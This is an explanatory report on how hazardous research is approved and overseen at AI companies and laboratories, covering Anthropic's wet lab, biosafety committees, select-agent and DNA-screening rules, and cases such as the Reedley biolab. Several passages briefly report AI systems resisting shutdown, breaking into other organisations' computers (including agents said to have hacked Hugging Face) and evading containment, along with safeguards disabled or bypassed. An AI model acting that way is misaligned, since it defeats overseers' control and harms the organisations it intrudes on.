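# Internal approval and oversight of hazardous research in AI labs

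## What is being controlled, and what counts as an approval

Internal approval is the procedure by which an AI company decides whether its own people may go ahead with hazardous work, and oversight is whatever allows someone else to check that decision. The work includes training, using and releasing AI models that could do serious harm, and some companies also buy and handle biological or chemical materials. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that it runs a wet lab (a laboratory for physical experiments) in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the Reuters report, which Business Standard carried, Anthropic had also advertised for someone to lead the lab's operations and increase its purchasing.

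### Anthropic's laboratory

Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Reuters that the company, much like most biotech firms, runs some experiments in its own facilities and some at outside partners. A spokesperson later said that the lab is not specifically for drug discovery, but declined to elaborate. SynBioBeta had already reported on the lab in *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs*, an account of a talk at a synthetic-biology conference in May 2026.

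Anthropic published its own account, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), on 23 September. It had formed a research group in the spring of 2026 to find out whether general AI models can speed up discovery in basic biology, and built a lab so that one team could both train Claude in biology and run the experiments. The group's first result began with a database search. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents (copies of the model, each working through its part of the task without step-by-step instruction) searched DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a row of short DNA repeats beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria, resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system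 that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and its novelty is disputed. A Copenhagen biologist told the New York Times that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years.

That dispute matters little for safety, which depends more on what material the lab handles. The public record on this is short and fairly reassuring. Anthropic says that the lab does not handle pathogens that can infect humans and that human scientists do all the experiments. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), an article that draws on Anthropic's post and on press reports, adds that the lab works only at biosafety levels 1 and 2, the lowest two of four levels of containment. Bot Mutiny found no source that disputes any of this, and there is no reason to think that Anthropic keeps dangerous pathogens.

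It is not known what the lab buys and from whom, which work goes to partners, or who inside the company has to agree before an order goes out. Bot Mutiny points out that Anthropic's post describes no institutional biosafety committee (the body that reviews an institution's work with recombinant genetic material and, often, with pathogens) and no outside audit. This is weak evidence, because one would not expect a company to list its committees in a post announcing an enzyme, and the committee may well exist. Still, outsiders have only Anthropic's few sentences to go on.

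The arrangement may also change. One of Reuters's unnamed sources said that Anthropic wants Claude to direct robotic equipment with limited human intervention, though the company's spokesperson called human oversight essential to safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has said that Claude may one day run lab equipment, "but we aren't doing that today". CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* calls the lab "AI-powered", which describes the search through the data better than the bench work. Kauderer-Abrams said the goal is to operate "at the largest possible scale". As the lab grows, more people will place more orders, and somebody will have to judge whether each one falls within what the company has agreed to.

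### Materials and models

Here, a hazardous material is a pathogen, toxin, toxic chemical, radioactive source or genetic construct whose possession or use can cause serious harm. A vial of such a material is scarce and sits in one place, where an inspector can open the freezer and check the contents against a list. The material usually also has to be ordered from a supplier, who can refuse the order, and this gives governments a convenient point to regulate. Berliner Zeitung's *OpenAI und Claude im Biolabor* reports that in June 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joined in an open letter asking the US Congress for stricter legal checks on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA.

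An AI model has no such point of sale when a company makes it for its own use. The model is a very large file of numbers, created inside the organisation that has to control it. Anyone with sufficient access can copy the file and leave the original in place, so a stock count would not reveal the theft. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that intruders might gain access to its models, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* lists the intruders the company had in mind: states, company insiders, and people who take a job there under a false identity. Laboratories also face theft by insiders, but a stock count can reveal a missing vial.

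It can also be unclear which version of a model the company approved. Developers save a model at intervals during training, and each saved state, or checkpoint, can behave differently from the one before. A safety test on Monday's checkpoint is good evidence about Friday's only if nothing important changed in between, and developers have to test again to find that out. Anthropic conceded in the same prospectus that new models might arrive so quickly that there is too little time to evaluate and safeguard them.

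A model may also act by itself. A pathogen can escape and multiply, but it can't work out what its containment is for and look for another way out, as a model might. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the prospectus ties the danger of catastrophe both to systems that people misuse or weaponise and to systems that replicate or operate with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic mentioned models that resist shutdown and models that get into other organisations' computers against the user's intent. The length of such a list is weak evidence of danger, since companies going public commonly disclose every risk they can think of, without giving probabilities. But OpenAI's agents had already hacked another organisation, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

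Biological samples are harder to track than the vial suggests, and AI models are in some ways easier. A technician can grow a hundred vials of a living culture from one, and a synthesis company can turn a DNA sequence in a computer file back into a molecule, so even an exact freezer inventory may not account for everything. Training a frontier model takes computing resources that are scarce and hard to hide. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity once all of it is in place, and a finance department would notice training on that scale. Copying a finished model, or giving it a new task and wider permissions, costs almost nothing by comparison, and these are the steps a company can most easily lose track of.

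Materials and models therefore need different approvals. For a material, the approver can specify the substance, quantity, room and people. Approving a model requires specifying the version, the use, and what the model may access while it runs, and expecting that the version will soon be out of date.

### Licence, registration, approval and review

People use these four words loosely, and the looseness does harm, because a project can have passed a "review" and still have nobody's permission.

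A licence is permission from the state to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, whatever the company thinks of the project. Radioactive sources are a familiar example. To register, an organisation tells the state who it is and what it has or wants to have, and the state may refuse the registration. Registration can work much like a licence when it must come first, as in US law, which requires laboratories to register before they possess select agents, the pathogens and toxins on a federal list.

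An internal approval is permission from the organisation itself, backed by company rules and employment contracts. An employee who proceeds without it may lose their job, but does not break the law by that alone. A review is advice, and the project can go ahead against it, however competent the reviewer or thorough the review.

The title of a process is a poor guide to whether it grants approval or only gives advice. A biosafety committee "reviews" research, but if the rules forbid work to begin before the committee agrees, the committee is approving it. A company may run an elaborate safety review whose conclusion a manager is free to set aside. It helps to ask whether a refusal would stop the project. If so, the process is an approval gate, meaning a point that a project may not pass until a named person or body has agreed. Otherwise the process is only advisory, however formal it is.

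None of the four can substitute for another. For example, a registration with the government does not show that the company wants a particular experiment, and the head of research cannot make possession lawful by signing off on it. Anthropic's statement that its lab works at the two lowest biosafety levels describes a limit the company has set for itself, which is not one of the four. The statement does not specify who may change the limit or who checks that each project stays within it.

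Control of AI models depends much more on internal approval. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told prospective investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. Developers constrain these decisions with safety frameworks, which are their own published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. The agreement on "superintelligence" that came out of a White House meeting with technology executives in September 2026 does not create anything like a licensing requirement, because it has no legal force, although President Trump called it morally binding.

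### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

An approval is one of several controls, which auditors sort by when they work. A preventive control stops an unwanted event, a detective control reveals that it has happened or is under way, and a corrective control limits the damage and fixes the problem.

AI companies use classifiers as a preventive control. These automated filters screen exchanges with a model and are meant to block, for instance, help with a biological weapon. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic went 11 months without these classifiers on its exchanges with contractors, and that it disclosed the gap in its own risk report. The gap does not mean that any contractor asked for, or got, help with a weapon, but it shows that a preventive control can fail quietly, because an unfiltered conversation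 looks normal to the people taking part. Anthropic's prospectus lists the inadvertent disabling of safeguards among the company's risks.

A detective control can find an activity only after it has begun. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group was manipulating Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world. By then, a small number of the intrusions had succeeded.

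Anthropic used correction in five cases that it made public in September 2026, all from biological research. In one, a user wanted Claude's help modifying the chikungunya virus, and in another the aim was to adapt bird flu to mammals. Anthropic says it blocked the accounts and informed government agencies. Some outsiders were sceptical of the company's account of how its systems might have served weapons development, so the cases are more useful as examples of this type of control than as evidence of how large the threat is.

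An approval gate is a preventive control and has the typical weakness of such controls. It applies only to the projects that people submit, as they submit them.

### Four kinds of unsanctioned project

"Unsanctioned" suggests a secret experiment at night, but work can lack proper approval in several less dramatic ways. The following division comes from no statute or standard. It is an ordering device, made up here to keep unlike cases apart. A project is unsanctioned if

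- nobody ever submitted it for approval;
- it has an approval, but the work goes outside the approved scope;
- it has an approval that rests on false or incomplete information; or
- someone allowed it who had no authority to do so.

A small case tests this division. A researcher has approval to work with HEK 293, a human kidney cell line grown in laboratories worldwide. She orders HEK 293T, a derivative with an added viral gene. The two are so similar in everyday use that colleagues mix up the names. Is her project unsanctioned?

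Whether the order is allowed depends first on how the approver worded the permission. If it covers "human cell lines at biosafety level 2", she is within it. If it covers HEK 293 by name, the order is outside the approved scope and belongs to the second kind. One could object that it belongs to the first kind, because nobody ever submitted work with HEK 293T. The purpose of the order seems the best way to settle this. If the cells are for the experiment that the company approved, she has overstepped an existing approval. If they are for a different experiment under the same project number, they belong to a project that nobody has submitted.

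Now suppose she knew when she applied that she would need both lines, but left one out because the added gene would have prompted questions. Then the approval is defective even for the part of the work it names, and the third kind applies. Or suppose she asked the laboratory manager, who said the lines were practically identical and told her to go ahead. If company rules let the manager grant minor changes, the order is properly approved. If they don't, the order falls under the fourth kind, even though she acted in good faith.

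So the same order can fall under any of the four headings or none, and sometimes under two at once, and the delivered goods alone don't show which. The headings are useful for identifying the remedy. A quick procedure for amendments would probably have prevented the overstep of scope, but it would do nothing about an applicant who conceals what she intends; for that, someone has to check the application against the facts. The manager's mistake calls for a list of who may sign for what. The headings don't measure danger, since ordering the wrong kidney cells is close to harmless and a project with every required signature may still be reckless.

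Borderline cases are normal with AI models. A team approved to use one checkpoint inside the company will have a slightly different one a week later, with further training and perhaps a new tool, and it will seem to the team like the same model. Whether the approval carries over again depends on its wording. But the team does not have to order the new checkpoint, so there is no purchasing clerk who could stop the change, as there was when the laboratory ordered its second cell line.

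## How a laboratory gets permission to acquire hazardous materials

In a well-run institution, a researcher gets approval for a hazardous material weeks before ordering it. The purchasing clerk relies on that approval to know what the laboratory may buy and which orders to stop. The full procedure begins with a written plan and ends with the destruction of the material, and the order comes about halfway through.

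### From the written plan to disposal

Suppose a virologist at a university wants a virus that her laboratory has never held. She first writes a protocol, a plan that names the virus, the experiments, the rooms, the people and the biosafety level. Then she and the university's biosafety officer assess how the virus could infect someone or leave the building, how bad that would be, and which precautions would prevent it. The protocol and the risk assessment usually go into one registration form, and anyone who later checks whether she kept to the plan has to compare her work with that form.

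The application form goes to the institutional biosafety committee (IBC). UNT Health's *IBC Charter/Principal Investigator's Guide to IBC* (2026) describes the procedure at a university in Fort Worth, Texas. The biosafety officer checks the form for gaps before the committee sees it. Two members then study the project and present it at a monthly meeting, where the committee votes. The applicant may not start work until she receives an approval letter. A researcher who already has approval for other work must submit an amendment to acquire a new infectious agent. A refusal stops the work, so the committee's review is an approval gate, although on policy the committee only advises the vice president for research.

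The researcher then submits a purchase request. A laboratory manager or budget holder usually decides on it, and may check little more than whether there is money. The request records what the researcher ordered and who agreed to pay. It is linked to the committee's decision only if the form includes an approval number and somebody looks that number up. UNT Health makes researchers responsible for keeping their registrations up to date, and its guide gives the purchasing office no role in the procedure.

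The supplier then decides for itself whether to sell. It may ask who the customer is, whether the delivery address belongs to a laboratory and what the material is for. The law requires these questions for some materials, and suppliers ask them about many others out of commercial caution. The supplier keeps the customer file, which is useful later because nobody at the laboratory can quietly edit it.

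Whoever receives the parcel should check it against the order, sign for it, and record the material's name, quantity, date and freezer location in the inventory. The head of the laboratory normally decides who may open the freezer, and a key list or electronic lock provides a record of access. If the virologist later wants to move the virus to another room or give some to a colleague, UNT Health requires another amendment, which the biosafety officer can approve alone.

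A laboratory's approval can expire while it still holds the material. UNT Health approves registrations for three years, and work under an expired one must stop immediately unless the committee has granted a written exemption. At a National Cancer Institute site in Frederick, Maryland, staff are told to close a container of used needles when it is about three-quarters full and send it through the safety office for incineration, according to committee minutes published by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026). When a laboratory disposes of a vial, it should also record the vial's removal from the inventory. Otherwise, nobody can tell from a stock count whether a missing vial was incinerated or stolen.

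### The committee at work

UNT Health's committee has at least five members, two of whom must have no affiliation with the university and represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. The vice president for research appoints the members for three-year terms, which gives management some influence over who sits on it. The biosafety officer is always a member and may also chair the committee. Members who work on a project, or have a financial or competing interest in it, may not review or vote on it. Stanford University (2026) also requires members with a conflict to leave the room, and does not count them towards the quorum while they are outside, according to the minutes of its May 2026 meeting.

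NIH's committee in Frederick needs eight voting members for a quorum and lists two community members. On 2 April 2026 it met by video for 66 minutes and dealt with six registrations. Nobody voted against any of them. The chair abstained once, and the minutes give no reason.

Despite the many unanimous votes, the committee exercises much of its control through what it requires before work may begin. One of the six projects involved mouse cells that a laboratory had altered with a lentiviral vector, a disabled virus that carries new genes into a cell. The committee considered these genes harmless but worried about the vector, which inserts itself into DNA, and pointed to cancers in patients who had received treatments of this type. A technician who pricked a finger while injecting a mouse could be at risk. The committee therefore approved the project on condition that the protocol specify a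 puncture-resistant glove for the hand that holds the tail, a ban on recapping needles, and a safety cabinet for all injections.

In April, Stanford's committee postponed a project on cancer cells carrying Epstein-Barr virus, which causes glandular fever. The researchers came in May to answer questions, including why they wanted to use a lentivirus when safer methods exist. The committee approved the work 9–0, provided that staff treat all the cells as infected. Another laboratory wanted to add St. Louis encephalitis virus, which mosquitoes carry, to an existing protocol. After a visit to its facilities six days before the meeting, the committee had no further questions and approved the addition 9–0. An outsider can't tell from such an entry whether the members read the file closely or barely looked at it.

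Someone also has to check that the researcher has met the conditions. At UNT Health, this can be the biosafety officer, the reviewers or the full committee at its next meeting, depending on the committee's decision. Members of Stanford's committee have agreed in writing that designated colleagues may check the changes, though any member can send the project back to the full committee. This can save the researcher a month, but most of the people who voted may never see the final text.

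Private companies have such committees too. Integral Molecular's *Institutional BioSafety Committee Notes* (2026) lists ten members, all with job titles at the company, a Philadelphia biotechnology firm that works only at the two lowest biosafety levels. One co-chair is the vice president for research and development and the other is the safety coordinator. The hour-long meeting was to cover five existing safety documents, two new ones, a risk assessment for recombinant DNA and all new projects for 2026. The attendance and voting fields are blank, so the document is closer to an agenda than to minutes, and the list may omit an outside member. But every listed member depends on the company for a salary, and an executive responsible for getting research done helps run the committee that can stop it. University committees also consist largely of colleagues, but at UNT Health at least two members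 can vote against a project without opposing their employer.

### Select agents

A laboratory that wants to acquire select agents must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, even if a committee has approved the work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program jointly. Possessing select agents without registration can be a crime, and the rules apply to private companies as well as universities.

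The applicant lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and the people who will have access. It also appoints a Responsible Official, who has enough authority to make the organisation comply and answers to the government for its compliance. The FBI carries out a security risk assessment of each person on the list. This checks for legal bars such as a serious criminal conviction, so a person with bad intentions but a clean record would pass. For the agents that the government considers most dangerous, the organisation must also assess whether each person is reliable.

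Even after a laboratory is registered, the programme must approve each transfer before the sender ships anything. The sender and the recipient fill in a form, and the recipient reports when the material arrives, so the government, the sender and the recipient all have a record of the transfer. Inspectors may come without warning and compare the inventory with the contents of the freezer.

Some weakened or less dangerous strains are exempt. One Stanford project used a strain of *Francisella novicida*, a relative of the bacterium that causes tularaemia, which is excluded from select agent status according to the minutes. Toxins are exempt in small quantities. Each toxin on the list has a threshold in milligrams, and a principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a project) whose total stock stays within it does not need a registration. The seller must still establish and document that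 the buyer has a legitimate use for the toxin. Limiting the quantity of a toxin also limits the harm it can do because a toxin, unlike a virus, does not multiply.

### Radiation, chemicals and the British rules

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or a state that has taken over the task, licenses an organisation for particular radioactive isotopes and quantities, and the supplier must verify the licence before shipping. Chemicals have no equivalent general licence. A laboratory can buy most toxic reagents on an ordinary account and must handle them under workplace-safety law, but it needs separate permission for certain groups, such as narcotics and chemical-warfare agents. Some materials belong to more than one regulated group. Ricin, for instance, is a select agent and also appears in the strictest schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

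In Britain, the duty to notify depends on the material or the activity, regardless of who funds the research. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, the occupier of a building must notify the Home Office before keeping listed pathogens or toxins there. The police can inspect the security arrangements, and the government can order the occupier to deny a particular person access. Separate rules require an employer to assess the risks of genetic modification work and to notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace regulator, before first using premises for it. The riskier classes of work also need the regulator's consent. A British laboratory like Anthropic's would therefore have to notify the regulator before it first modified a microbe, even if it never kept a listed pathogen.

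### Gain-of-function research after May 2025

Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. US policy on it has been unsettled since the spring of 2025. A stricter federal policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and federally funded institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, the White House issued Executive Order 14292, which gave its science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The replacement came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

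The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Two conditions have to be met. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing significant harm to society. The outcomes are:

- making the agent more harmful;
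- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Research that could *potentially* lead to one of these outcomes may still receive funding. The principal investigator first has to state in writing whether her project falls into either category. If she thinks it may, she weighs the risks against the benefits with an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five experts without conflicts of interest. If an agency is considering funding the project, they also write a plan to change the experiments so that none falls under the ban. A single federal review body then makes a recommendation to the agency, if possible within 90 days. If the research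 turns out to meet the definition, the investigator must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report such a result, she and her institution can lose eligibility for federal life-science funds for up to five years.

The government calls this a move from lists to risk. Dangerous experiments with unlisted viruses are now covered, but more depends on judgement. For example, "potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and two competent committees could easily disagree about whether an experiment meets that standard.

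Much of the policy also depends on guidance from the funding agencies. One passage gives them 120 days to issue it and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, kept on hold all projects that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous until the agency's own requirements were ready. University procedures also need updating. UNT Health's guide, last revised in January 2026, still refers researchers to the rules that the July policy replaced.

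The prohibition doesn't cover work done purely on computers, even work to design a new form of biological agent, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent and the research would meet either definition. A company that designs organisms with AI can therefore do a good deal of work before these rules apply.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

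The July policy governs experiments. Another policy that followed from the same executive order covers the purchase of made-to-order DNA and RNA, which many experiments begin with. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a supplier screens an order by comparing the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order.

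The US government first recommended screening orders for synthetic DNA in 2010, as voluntary good practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how an order by President Biden later made screening a condition of federal funding, and how the executive order of May 2025 left that requirement in doubt. The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the executive order. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, explains that recipients of federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight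 years, and screen every order of 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) or more, using a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Special rules apply to benchtop machines because they let a laboratory bypass the supplier. Except for limited offline use, a new machine must not run a job unless a verified screening tool has authorised it. This builds the approval step into the equipment, so a researcher in a hurry can't overlook it.

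Biosecurity experts mostly welcomed the policy but identified gaps in it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese digest of a report in *Science*, collects their comments. Drew Endy of Stanford saw the change from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected that someone could stay below the length limit by ordering short pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed to the many benchtop machines already in use, which the policy doesn't cover, and to methods of altering DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

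Screening in one country also does not cover orders placed in others. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34 per cent, and warns that customers rejected by American companies could order from suppliers that do not screen. Hopkins (2026) argues more hopefully in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American requirements to keep American customers. That seems plausible for large firms that sell worldwide, but a small supplier with no American customers would not have that incentive.

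### A company without federal money

Both 2026 policies are enforced through federal life-science funding. An institution that takes such funding must assess all its life-science research under the gain-of-function policy, including privately funded work, and report potentially dangerous projects once a year. An institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. If it doesn't, it may have trouble getting federal grants or contracts later, but that may not matter to a company with billions in private capital. The government acknowledges in a footnote that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research. The DNA policy has the same limit. NTI notes that suppliers with both federally funded and other customers may decide to screen everyone, but they don't have to.

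The NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA, which UNT Health follows in setting up its committee, also come from a research funder. If a company that has never taken NIH money has a biosafety committee, it therefore probably has one voluntarily or because a local law or a contract with a partner requires it.

Select agent rules bind everyone and cover most of the pathogens that people worry about as biological weapons, so the gap matters more for new or modified organisms that are on no list. AI tools are likely to make those organisms easier to design.

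In an invented example of ordinary purchasing, an AI company with its own laboratory and no federal life-science funding orders three items from American suppliers: HEK 293 cells (the human kidney line from the earlier example), a ready-made lentiviral vector, and a toxin on the select agent list. The legal position is roughly as follows.

| Order | Federal permission to possess it | Biosafety committee | Supplier's check |
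|---|---|---|---|
| HEK 293 cells | None | Only if local law, a contract or company policy requires it | The supplier's own terms |
| Lentiviral vector | None | The same | The supplier's own terms |
| Toxin, within the threshold | None | The same | Seller must establish and document a legitimate use |
| Toxin, above the threshold | Registration, security risk assessments, approval of the transfer | The same | Seller may ship only after the government approves the transfer |

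Workplace-safety law applies to all three, so the company must still protect and train the people who handle them. But it probably needs only its own approval for the vector. A laboratory in Frederick could not use cells altered with the same type of vector until a committee had reviewed its use of gloves and needles, even though the biology and the risk to the technician are the same.

Whether the company needs a registration for the toxin depends on how much the investigator already has, and the purchase request doesn't include that amount. Someone has to add the amount in the new vial to the existing stock before the order goes out. If two colleagues order separately for the same investigator, each order may look exempt while the total is above the limit, so keeping the purchase lawful depends partly on an accurate inventory.

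Legislation could close the gap for synthetic DNA. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law that covers every supplier, whoever the buyer is. In an open letter, Amodei and Altman joined others in calling for mandatory record-keeping as well as screening (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). Such a law would also apply to orders from their own companies' laboratories.

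### The burden on low-risk work

Extending these requirements to every private laboratory would revive researchers' old complaint that biosafety review takes too much time for low-risk work. Published minutes give that complaint some support. NIH's committee in Frederick asked one laboratory to correct "Do PPE" to "Don PPE" (personal protective equipment) and another to replace a link to a list of disinfectants. At UNT Health, the deadline is three weeks before the meeting, and a researcher who misses it may have to wait another month. The university advises researchers to allow at least six months if a project might count as gain-of-function research. 王 reports that Esvelt, who supports the new DNA policy, expects it to create an enormous amount of work for biosafety officers.

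The usual reply is to tier the review so that the committee spends its time on projects that could hurt someone. Committees already do this to some extent. UNT Health's biosafety officer may approve minor amendments alone, including a new cell line if the registration already contains a similar one. The researcher who wanted HEK 293T as well as HEK 293 would probably have needed only one signature there, with no meeting. The list of minor changes does not include buying a new infectious agent. In Frederick, the biosafety officer or a lead reviewer can give preliminary approval between meetings, and two amendments adding human cell lines received it before the April meeting. One was the committee chair's. There is no reason to suspect anything improper, but the minutes should have named the person who approved it.

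Tiering is clearly better than sending every cell line to a full committee, and it is a good starting point for a company setting up a laboratory. It depends on each project being put in the right tier, and the first classification is normally made by the researcher, who knows the work best but also has the most to gain from a low tier. The cheapest safeguard is to check a sample of the projects classed as harmless. Under the gain-of-function policy, the federal review body may audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of these negative statements each year.

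## Why hazardous purchases and projects go unreviewed

Auditors who sample negative statements can only pick from the ones researchers have filed. Some hazardous work never reaches a reviewer, and some gets through because its paperwork is false or mistaken. In most public cases, someone noticed the problem by accident or while doing a different job.

### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a Californian farming town of 26,000 people, saw a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that had supposedly been empty for more than a decade. Inside, she found people in lab coats, rows of freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 laboratory mice. The site had no laboratory license. *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, links it to Universal Meditech (UMI), a company that sold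 COVID-19 tests, and to its head, Jia Bei Zhu, who was living under a false name.

UMI's work is the clearest example of work that nobody submitted for review, though it is hard to say who should have reviewed it. A private company without federal research money doesn't need an institutional biosafety committee. The select agent rules did not apply to any of the pathogens that officials identified. A city permit would have brought in an inspector, but the company never applied for one.

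The suppliers were the only remaining check on UMI, which bought pathogens from accredited American laboratories. The House Select Committee on the CCP found no evidence that sellers vet pathogen buyers when the law doesn't require it. The committee pointed out that customers must show photo identification to buy some cold medicines, because they contain an ingredient of methamphetamine, but not to buy most pathogens. It also cited a 1984 attack in Oregon, in which members of a religious group sickened more than 700 people with salmonella bought from a US laboratory. But even a careful supplier might have sold to UMI, because the company had a corporate filing, a website and a range of diagnostic tests, and test makers have good reasons to buy pathogens.

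Imports need a CDC permit, but CDC learns of an import only if the importer applies for one or someone intercepts the parcel. The committee found documents suggesting that some imports had no permit, although CDC's inspectors had reported seeing no import or shipping records.

Employees are often the first to know when something is wrong, and Zhu seems to have chosen his with that in mind. *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California, says he hired inexperienced people who would not ask questions, including supermarket workers and mobile phone salespeople. Several testified that they had known it was wrong to make false claims about the tests, but feared they would lose their jobs and that Zhu would hurt them.

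An outsider had seen the pathogens before the code officer did. In mid-2022, a customer who was suing UMI over its tests obtained a court-ordered inspection of the company's previous site in Fresno. It revealed refrigerators with pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers, and an animal room that was open to the rest of the building. UMI then moved to Reedley, taking the pathogens with it, and changed its name. The prosecutors say Zhu moved to escape the lawsuit, while the congressional report mentions a fire and a threat of eviction. The authorities in Reedley did not know about the pathogens until the officer saw the hose.

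Even then, the authorities were slow to find out what was there. The officer told the FBI, which closed its inquiry after about two months because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property. Local officials searched the building with a warrant in March 2023. They say that CDC refused to talk to them, and hung up on some calls, until their congressman intervened. CDC staff came in May and used the labels to list at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. They tested nothing, although many vials had no label or one in a code that nobody could fully decipher, and they declined local officials' offer to pay for tests. In July, local officials destroyed the samples under a court order. While clearing the building, they reported a freezer labelled "Ebola", but no photograph of it was available.

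Federal prosecutors and congressional investigators disagree about how dangerous the animals and pathogens were. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), CDC and FBI attributed them to a failed attempt to manufacture COVID tests and found no risk to humans. The House Select Committee on the CCP considers the risk unknowable because nobody tested the vials. It also doubts the explanation, since there is little market for tests for most of the listed pathogens.

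The prosecutors' account of the purpose seems more likely. It fits a company that was selling tests, and CDC thought the tuberculosis and COVID samples looked like patient specimens rather than laboratory cultures. The committee itself concluded that, apart from Ebola, the labelled pathogens did not fit a weapons programme. But reading labels can't establish that the vials were harmless, and the workers who looked after the mice had little protection if the vials were dangerous.

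In May 2026, a jury found Zhu guilty on 12 counts of fraud, distributing misbranded devices and lying to the FDA. None of the counts concerned the pathogens, which still surprises Reedley's city manager, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). The rules make this less surprising, because keeping the vials was probably not a federal offence if they held what their labels indicated, although importing some of them without a permit may have been. Zhu's lawyers have since asked for a new trial. That motion is set for 16 November 2026 and the sentencing for 14 December, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

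### Forgotten smallpox

A respectable institution can also hold a pathogen without knowing it. On 1 July 2014, FDA scientists were clearing a cold-storage room on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, before a move. They found six vials labelled as variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The vials probably dated from the 1950s, and CDC tests found live virus in two of them.

Smallpox is controlled about as strictly as any material can be. Under an international agreement, only two laboratories may keep the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Russia. It is also a select agent in the United States, but a laboratory can register only what it believes it has. A stock count would reveal that a listed vial was missing, but to find an unlisted one, someone has to open every box, including those in rooms that nobody has used for years.

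The people who put the vials there may have broken no rule, since the vials were older than the rules. The FDA had also taken over the laboratory from NIH in the early 1970s. After the discovery, NIH searched all its laboratories and found small amounts of other select agents, including a very old bottle of ricin. That search was the right response, but it was possible only because the first find was so embarrassing. A young company has an advantage because it starts with empty freezers, and it keeps that advantage as long as somebody records each delivery and clears out the boxes of people who leave.

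### Samples at the airport

In another case involving NIH, prosecutors accuse two of its scientists of not disclosing material they knew they had. On 25 January 2026, Vincent Munster, a virologist who heads a section at NIH's Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Montana, landed in Detroit with a research fellow. They had been in the Republic of Congo, which had an mpox outbreak. Customs officers asked about a large black case. IBTimes UK's *Vials Found in Large Case at Detroit Airport* reports that, according to prosecutors, the men said it held diagnostic and testing equipment, and that officers found 113 vials inside.

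The FBI examined 20 of the vials, according to *Hamilton lab at center of scrutiny* (Dowd, 2026). Seventeen contained deactivated mpox virus, which could no longer infect anyone. One contained chickenpox virus, and two contained human DNA.

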